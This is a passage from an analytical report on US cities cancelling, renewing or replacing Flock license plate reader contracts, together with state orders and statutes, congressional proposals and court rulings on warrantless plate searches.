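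Austin let its Flock contract expire first, in June 2025, and passed its oversight ordinance ten months later. When El Paso shut down its cameras, the council also required officials to get its approval before deploying cameras in the future, which is the central rule of most oversight ordinances. A fight over cameras can evidently lead to an ordinance, as it did years earlier in Seattle and Oakland.

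The cancellations therefore show that a local government can get rid of a surveillance system without an ordinance. This doesn't mean ordinances are useless, since an ordinance applies mainly before a purchase, and every place on the list had already agreed to a purchase or a trial. The list leaves out cities that turned the cameras down at the start, such as Bay City, Michigan, which voted 6 to 2 against going ahead with a Flock contract after the ACLU testified there.

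Some of the cancellations strengthen the case for an earlier review. The council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a Flock contract and unanimously rescinded it a day later. Grafton, Massachusetts, cancelled one month after its cameras went into use, and Stoughton, Wisconsin, cancelled after three months. Those towns held their real debate after they had signed, and a required hearing might have prompted it earlier. But nobody might have come to the hearing, as happened in Oakland in 2010.

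### Replacing, refusing and renewing

A city that leaves Flock may still use plate readers. On October 21, Reno's council voted 5 to 2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers to replace the city's Flock cameras, as Heath (2026) reported in *Flock is out in Reno*. The agreement may commit the city for longer than the Flock contract that residents had campaigned against. Unless it allows an early exit, the next scheduled decision will be in 2034.

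Denver also switched to Axon, but for one year and with 50 readers instead of 111. Switching vendors can thus reduce surveillance, even though the city keeps the same capability. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew with Flock and gave its police 120 days to find a company that offers more control over the data. Its mayor, Julia Arata-Fratta, said, "Our city is not against the technology" (Lee 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*).

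If the problem was that Flock changed settings without permission or claimed too many rights over the data, a competitor with a better contract could help. Switching companies does not help residents who object to a searchable record of where everyone drives. Centers (2026) makes this point in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, as does the ACLU, which lists nine other companies that sell plate readers.

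Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, did about as much as a buyer could to find a better vendor. It asked for companies with a history of transparency and a public dashboard, and got six proposals. Staff recommended Motorola, with 24 cameras instead of the 34 the city had from Flock. Police Chief Greg Galliano said the department had built its own standards into the contract and that the cameras had helped with hit-and-runs and burglaries.

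*Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that on September 8, three days before the Flock contract expired, four council members voted to reject a new one and the vice mayor abstained. Council member Robin López said that another agency using Flock had wrongly run López's plate as a stolen vehicle. John Miki wanted the police to have good tools but voted no, citing residents' lack of trust in the companies and in whoever else might get the data. Better contract terms could not have fully resolved the concern about who else might get the data.

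Englewood, Colorado, unanimously cancelled its Flock contract and rejected a proposal for Axon cameras. Tempe, Arizona, and Pulaski County, Missouri, also said they wouldn't hire another company, and Princeton, Texas, dropped both Flock and Motorola. In these places, at least, the decision was about the technology and not just the vendor.

Other councils kept Flock. Oklahoma City's council voted 5–3 in August to renew its contract, the third renewal since 2023 and the first with new controls. No resident spoke in favor of the company at the meeting, according to the Oklahoma City Free Press, and only one of the five members who voted yes spoke in favor of the contract. The controls, which limit how officers use the data, were a response to the opposition.

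In September the council in Carrollton, a suburb of Dallas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras despite complaints about surveillance, transparency and cost, as Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*. Plano, another Dallas suburb, disabled its cameras the same month after the governor's order on state funding. Cleveland extended its contract for six months while it prepares to take bids in 2027.

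Dunwoody's mayor, Lynn Deutsch, gave one of the more specific defenses of renewing a camera contract. Her Georgia suburb has three million square feet of shops, and 85% of its crime occurs in the commercial area. Deutsch said the city had lost stores and hundreds of jobs to shoplifting. A city with this problem may reasonably value the cameras more than a residential town does, although nobody seems to have measured how much theft they prevent in Dunwoody.

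The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a national list of renewals. Local news covers councils that vote to remove their cameras, but a routine renewal may pass on the consent calendar without a story. The share of councils that left, out of all those that considered it, is therefore unknown. Opponents nearly always won if 300 councils considered leaving, but usually lost if 3,000 did.

The cancellations could also help settle whether the cameras work. Flock warns that cases will take longer to solve without the cameras. More than 200 places have shut theirs down, in different months and for reasons that mostly had little to do with local crime. Researchers could compare how many stolen cars police recovered before and after the shutdowns, using similar towns that kept their cameras as a control.

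### How a network can shrink

In October, the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would let its Flock contract expire in July 2027. The mayor gave the unusual reason that the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County had voted that month to end its own contract early.

The remark makes sense because a city that pays for its own cameras also gets to search other people's. Roughly speaking, it will keep the system as long as

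$$a + bN > c + p$$

where *a* is the value of its own cameras, *N* is the number of useful cameras elsewhere, *b* is the value of being able to search each of them, *c* is the price and *p* is the political cost of keeping the system. When a neighbor leaves, *N* falls. If the departure makes the news, *p* may rise as well. A city that was close to the line can then cross it, and its departure lowers *N* for the next one.

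Flock's network became more useful to police as it added cameras and places to search, which helped the company grow. Brian Hofer, the director of Secure Justice, expects the cancellations to weaken the network by leaving police with fewer of both.

Nationally, there is little sign of this yet. About one customer in twenty has left and new ones are still joining, so an officer who searches the whole country would hardly notice. But nearby cameras matter most, because most cars stay close to home, and the cancellations are clustered. Police around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, or in the Florida Panhandle have probably lost far more than 5% of the cameras they relied on. The single remark by Richmond's mayor is weak evidence of a chain reaction, since the mayor may have found it easier to call the cameras less useful than to call them wrong.

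Many residents also remain under surveillance when one local government cancels its contract and others nearby do not. The town of Newburgh, which surrounds much of the city of the same name, continues to use Flock. In Ohio, the city of Athens ended its contract while Athens County renewed. Asheville's council voted to cancel in August, but cameras belonging to other municipalities still stand inside the city limits.

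## State and federal rules, and the argument over who should decide

Asheville's council couldn't remove other municipalities' plate readers, but North Carolina's legislature could have. Whether a state should step in depends partly on how much towns differ in what they want from their police, and partly on how much one town's cameras affect people who live elsewhere.

### The case for local decisions

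Crump documented how federal grants brought surveillance into Seattle, Oakland and San Diego with little local debate, but still wants cities to decide. *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021) points out that communities differ in their crime rates, their politics and how far they can trust their police. Where a department has spent years under court supervision, residents may reasonably refuse a tool that people in a town with competent police would accept. Crump rejected federal limits on how police use the technology, arguing that local control is the main way voters control the police.

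Ira Rubinstein, a legal scholar at New York University, called this approach "privacy localism" in a 2018 article about Seattle and New York City. Both cities were trying to fill gaps in federal and state law. The Constitution offers little protection against surveillance in public places, and the federal and state privacy acts generally don't cover records that local agencies hold. Rubinstein argued that local laws let cities experiment and let residents take part, and that higher levels of government shouldn't override them.

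Towns want different things. Dunwoody, where most crime happens around the shops, kept its cameras, while Albany, California, rejected even a supplier that had agreed to the city's standards. A single rule on whether to have cameras would have overruled one of them. But the argument for local control assumes that someone local makes a decision. Flagstaff's council first approved its cameras in the same vote as the painting of water tanks, so the approval was not much of a judgment about local crime or trust in the police.

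### When one town's cameras affect another

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates showed that if people in different places want different amounts of a public service, letting each place choose leaves people at least as well off as giving every place the same amount. This result, known as the decentralization theorem, assumes that central provision wouldn't be cheaper and that one place's choice doesn't affect people elsewhere, but neither assumption fits license plate readers well.

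Suppose a council is deciding how many cameras, *q*, to have. If it cares only about its own residents, it will add cameras until one more is no longer worth its cost. The best number for everyone satisfies

$$b(q) + e(q) = c(q)$$

where *b* is the net benefit of one more camera to the town's residents, after subtracting their loss of privacy, *c* is its cost, and *e* is its effect on everyone outside the town. If *e* is negative, the council buys too many cameras. If *e* is positive, it buys too few.

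*e* could be positive or negative. A camera in Tiburon may help police elsewhere catch a thief, which benefits people who paid nothing for it, but drivers from other towns also lose some privacy. So spillovers alone don't prove that there is too much surveillance.

However, the rules of Flock's network treat these two effects differently. A city that lets other police search its cameras can search theirs in return, which gives its police a reason to be useful to outsiders. Out-of-town drivers get no compensation and can't vote in the city's elections. This probably leads cities to install more cameras and share more access than would be best for everyone.

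Cave Creek, Arizona, gave data sharing as its main reason for leaving Flock. Gioino reported that outside agencies could search the town's data, and that officials concluded they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once the information had left the town's jurisdiction. Leaving solved this problem for the town's own cameras but didn't protect residents who drive past cameras in other towns.

Most of the spillover comes from sharing, so a state could address it by setting rules on who may search camera data, while still letting each town decide whether to have cameras. A town that shared with nobody would still record visitors, but police elsewhere couldn't search those records.

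### Small buyers and common standards

Oates's other assumption fails because some of the work of buying surveillance technology is much cheaper to do once than to repeat in every town. Testing a plate reader's error rate costs about the same whether one town or five thousand use the results. Few small departments could run an experiment like Vallejo's or check a contract as closely as Berkeley's oversight board did.

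Small towns also have little bargaining power, because a company with thousands of customers can do without one that rents four cameras. Buying together helps towns get a lower price, but a town that joins another city's contract usually accepts the other terms of that contract too, as Flagstaff's purchase shows.

Some supporters of police technology also want higher levels of government to do more. *Police Tech*, a report from ITIF, a think tank that favors faster adoption, recommends that the Justice Department independently test products that may be biased, to guide what police buy. ITIF also wants federal funding to depend on meeting minimum cybersecurity standards, federal statisticians to study whether the technology works, and states to regulate the data police collect and require more transparency. It opposes bans, which it argues would deprive the public of substantial benefits,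 and thinks some critics rely on worst-case speculation.

Federal testing is the easiest of these ideas to support, because it would help a council whatever its politics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition software that companies submit. A similar test of plate readers could provide the accuracy information that many AI vendors left off the GovAI Coalition's forms. But it would miss some important errors. The 161 wrong alerts in Los Angeles probably came from outdated police records, so even a perfectly accurate camera would have produced them.

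### Florida and Texas step in

On August 31, 2026, the Florida Department of Transportation revoked all the permits it had given local police for plate readers beside state highways. Police had 30 days to remove the devices before the department would remove them itself, according to The Capitolist's *FDOT Revokes Permits for License Plate Readers on State Highways* (2026). The department also said it would approve no more. In its memo, it mentioned an exponential increase in the devices and "concerning reports of misuse, data privacy concerns, and surveillance schemes", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Florida Bans Flock Cameras, License Plate Readers From State Roads* (2026).

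Governor Ron DeSantis had said a few days earlier that a drive to a popular highway store was "none of the government's damn business", The Record reported. This was a change of direction, since he had previously approved millions of dollars for plate readers, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads after approving millions* (2026).

The order covered less than the headlines suggested. It didn't apply to city and county roads, where most of the readers are, as Washington Examiner's *Florida agencies blocked from putting Flock cameras on state highways* (2026) explained. Local agencies therefore still had a choice, and they made different ones:

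| Agency | Response to the order |
|---|---|
| Tampa police | Said they would remove the 17 readers on state roads, and defended the technology |
| Jacksonville sheriff | Stopped using plate readers throughout the county the same day |
| Okaloosa County sheriff | Began removing cameras and suspending the program |

The Tampa Police Department (2026) said its license plate readers had helped solve homicides and robberies. In the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026), Sheriff T.K. Waters cited a responsibility to listen to citizens' concerns. The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office also went beyond what the memo required. The governor's public opposition seems to have influenced these two sheriffs more than the order's legal force. It may have given them a reason to drop cameras that were already becoming unpopular, or made keeping them harder to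 defend.

Gillespie and Comas reported in *Fla. bans ALPRs installed by local law enforcement from all state roads* that many local agencies disliked the order because they consider plate readers critical to fighting crime. Florida politicians of both parties wanted broader limits, according to Saunders (2026) in *Florida puts license plate cameras on the clock*. A Florida Senate staff analysis describes a bill that proposed to authorize plate readers on private property and limit how their owners could use the data.

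On August 28, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Cities could keep their cameras if they paid for them, but El Paso and several smaller cities and counties ended their contracts. The state had been paying El Paso's bill, so its decision supports the idea that cities accept some surveillance because someone else pays for it. The evidence is weak, though, because public anger at Flock was also at its height and could also explain the cancellations.

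News reports describe the Texas order as applying to Flock cameras, while Florida's covers plate readers from every company. If the reports are complete, a Texas agency could still use state money to buy plate readers from Motorola or Axon, which would be vendor substitution at the state level.

Neither governor needed a new law, so both acted quickly, and a later governor could reverse either order just as easily. States can also use their roads to expand surveillance. In July 2026, police in North Carolina gained approval to put plate readers on state highways after years of opposition from both parties, according to *Flock off* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the cameras.

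### What state laws require

A statute can last longer than a governor's order and cover every local agency. California, Minnesota and Virginia have quite different laws on plate readers. These are their main terms as the legislatures first passed them:

| | California (2015) | Minnesota (2015) | Virginia (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long local police may keep data they don't need for a case | No fixed limit | 60 days | 21 days |
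| Whom they may share with | Public agencies in California | Agencies with reasonable suspicion that the data are relevant to an active criminal investigation | Mainly other police in Virginia, for purposes the law permits |
| Main enforcement | Lawsuits by people whom a violation harmed | Independent audits every two years, and a state power to suspend use | Criminal penalties for deliberate misuse |

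New Hampshire went much further than these three. Its police must delete a plate record within three minutes unless, for example, it leads to an arrest or citation or matches a vehicle they are looking for. They can still get an alert when a stolen car passes, and finding stolen cars is the use that experiments support best. But they can't look up where other cars have been, a capability that detectives value and privacy advocates fear.

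Time limits reduce what officers can find, whatever their reason for searching. In March 2026, San Jose's council cut its limit from one year to 30 days, according to CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group whose California branch was suing the city. If the cameras read about the same number of plates each day, this reduces the stored records by

$$1 - \frac{30}{365} \approx 92\%$$

In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required most police in the state to delete the data after 60 days. Flock's new default of seven days is shorter than that and the limits in Minnesota and Virginia, but customers can change it.

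Data-sharing rules are harder to enforce. Search logs have recorded thousands of searches that seem to break California's rules. The law lets people sue if a violation has harmed them, but drivers will rarely know that a search took place, and those who find out may struggle to prove harm. In July 2026 an appeals court held that a company's collection of plate data was not harmful in itself, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm* (2026).

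One lawsuit over license plate data ended too early to test the law much. A resident sued San Francisco in December 2025 for sharing its plate data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*. The resident alleged that police in Georgia and Texas had searched the data on behalf of ICE, but dropped the case a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Resident Drops Suit Over License Plate Readers* (2026).

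Minnesota's approach is more promising because an auditor can look for violations without waiting for a victim to discover one. The Illinois audit of Flock's data sharing shows that this can work. California's attorney general has sued El Cajon, but suing one city at a time is a slow way to check hundreds of agencies.

State law can also prevent cities from setting stricter limits. Texas in 2017 and Florida in 2019 passed laws forbidding local policies that restrict cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Although neither law was written about plate readers, a city in either state that kept its cameras and refused to let ICE search them would probably risk a legal challenge. Removing the cameras might be safer for the city, and could leave federal agents with less data even though the laws were meant to increase cooperation.

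### Congress and its money

On August 26, 2026, the day Tempe and Cave Creek turned off their cameras, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Flock and gave the company until September 8 to hand over documents. "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he wrote. Hours later Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent at the opposite end of the political spectrum, promised to introduce legislation to stop "Flock and AI mass surveillance". In September there was still no specific federal framework for plate readers.

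Congress could also influence local police through grants. Crump's 2021 proposal would make federal money for surveillance technology depend on three things:

1. The police write an assessment of the technology's benefits and its effects on civil rights.
2. Local elected representatives approve the purchase through a public process.
3. They also approve a use policy, which must include how the police will judge whether the technology works.

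Crump modeled this proposal on the local oversight ordinances that existed by then. Those covered only a few cities, and Crump argued that only the federal government could apply the same rules widely across the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Former officials told Crump that federal agencies would often have no authority to enforce such conditions, because the laws behind the grants don't require a local vote. Congress would probably have to change those laws. If it didn't, Crump suggested a voluntary pledge by police leaders.

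The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020, which Congress didn't pass, would have withheld some federal funding from states and cities that didn't adopt their own moratorium on face recognition. That would have been a more forceful use of grants than Crump's conditions, which only require each city to make its own decision.

### What the courts have settled

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. If looking up a car's past movements in plate-reader records counts as a search, police generally need a warrant, and if it doesn't, the amendment places no limit on it. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it counts. Courts that allow the practice have relied on *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case in which police followed a car with the help of a radio beeper. The Supreme Court held in that case that people driving on public roads have no reasonable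 expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another.

Phones have received more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police conduct a search when they get a phone company's records of where someone's phone has been. Phones go almost everywhere their owners do, including into homes and doctors' offices, and the records let police trace the past movements of people they had no reason to suspect at the time.

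Two Norfolk residents argued that the city's 176 Flock cameras were similar. On January 27, 2026, a federal judge disagreed because the cameras didn't capture the whole of people's movements, according to the *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) by the Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school. WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026) reported that the judge also warned that the cameras might violate people's rights in the future. Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) called the decision "A Clear Win On These Facts", which implies that other facts could lead to a different result. The case went to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and in April the Policing Project filed a brief there supporting the residents.

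Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection for phones. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google provide data on phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. Six justices agreed that this was a search. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan rejected the government's arguments that a couple of hours of data was too little to count and that users had voluntarily given their locations to Google. The court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

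*Chatrie* weakens the argument that police can search plate data without a warrant because the city's cameras record only part of a person's movements. The court refused to make an exception for small amounts of phone data. But that reasoning applies only if people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, and the ruling leaves largely intact the argument that they have none in plate data. Kagan emphasized that Google's records can show which floor of a building someone is on and that many people use them as a personal journal. Plate data has neither feature, since it comes from photographs of cars on public roads.

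The amount of data also differs greatly. Google's Location History recorded a phone about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in the *Carpenter* records. In an Oklahoma case, a Flock search returned just over 50 sightings of a car over a month, or about two a day. Those sightings still showed a trip from Oklahoma to the California border and back.

The driver in that case, Melisa Kyle, passed a sheriff's deputy parked by a highway. Constantin's *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the deputy searched for Kyle's car only because it had California plates. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), the deputy gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as reasons for the search before seeing any violation. The deputy later stopped Kyle for following another car too closely, and officers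 searched Kyle's car. Prosecutors charged Kyle with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute.

On October 1, 2026, federal judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search violated the Fourth Amendment. Relying on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, Hill called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence police gathered after the search began. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma had reached the opposite conclusion. Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

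The next day, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over warrantless searches in San Jose, which has about 500 plate readers. Two nonprofits had brought the case under the state constitution. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that the judge followed an earlier California appeals court decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit* reports that the city had compared its network to ordinary surveillance cameras, while lawyers for the nonprofits compared it to phone tracking. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) of EFF, which represents the nonprofits, called the decision wrong and promised an appeal.

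A separate federal lawsuit against San Jose continues. Three residents filed it in April 2026 and want to represent every San Jose driver the cameras have photographed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*.

Most courts will probably keep allowing warrantless plate searches until an appeals court rules otherwise. But most of the existing decisions came before *Chatrie*, so their number is a weaker guide to future rulings than it looks. San Jose's council shortened the city's data retention period while the first lawsuit was pending, so a lawsuit may help change a city's policy even if it fails in court.

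### Which failure each proposal would fix

| Proposal | Main failure it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants that require a local vote | Purchases that nobody debated | Systems that cities, states, donors or vendors pay for |
| State minimum that cities may exceed | Neighboring towns with weak rules, and uncontrolled sharing | Cameras in other states |
| Warrant rule | Officers who search without a good reason | Data collection and hot-list alerts |
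| Federal testing | Small buyers who can't check a vendor's claims | Bad police records and misuse |

A grant condition would have made the biggest difference in San Diego, where the public barely knew that the body supervising face recognition existed. Oakland's council did vote, but with almost no discussion, so requiring a vote alone would have changed little there. The impact assessment and use policy might have helped more by giving members something specific to question. Neither would have affected the Texas insurance fee or the gifts in Las Vegas, although a state could put similar conditions on its own grants.

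A condition that applies only to new purchases would also miss most of the thousands of agencies that already have plate readers. Congress could reach more departments by attaching conditions to the FBI's hot list, which police use whether or not they take federal money. There is a precedent for this, since departments that use the FBI's criminal databases already have to follow its security rules.

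A state minimum standard deals best with spillovers inside the state. If every town must delete data after 21 days, residents get that protection wherever they drive in the state, and a town can still choose a shorter limit, such as seven days. The legislature should write that freedom into the law, because otherwise someone may argue in court that the state's limit replaces stricter local ones.

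States can also forbid their own police to share data with outsiders, but they can't control cameras in other states. A resident of Kansas City, Missouri, who drives to work in Kansas would be subject to two sets of rules. Only Congress could set a minimum for both states. A federal minimum would reduce the experimentation Rubinstein valued only if federal law also barred stricter local rules.

A warrant rule addresses a different problem, which is that an officer can search thousands of cameras by typing one word. In Kyle's case, for example, no judge would have issued a warrant because of a California license plate. A judge also provides a check from outside the department, which Flock's alerts to administrators don't. But the software would have to block searches that need a warrant until someone entered one, because an officer stalking a former partner would not ask a judge for permission.

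Requiring a warrant for every search would put a heavy burden on police. San Jose's police searched plate data more than 261,000 times in a little over a year, or nearly 700 times a day, according to EFF. They couldn't get 700 warrants a day, and detectives often search for a car early in a case, before they have the evidence a judge would require. As a compromise, Minnesota requires police to have reasonable suspicion to look up stored data, but generally requires a warrant to use plate readers to track a suspect. Another option would be to require a warrant only for data older than a few days, with an exception for emergencies.

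Even the strictest of these rules would not cover hot-list alerts, because no officer runs a search to trigger them. It would therefore not protect a driver whom police stop because of an outdated theft report.
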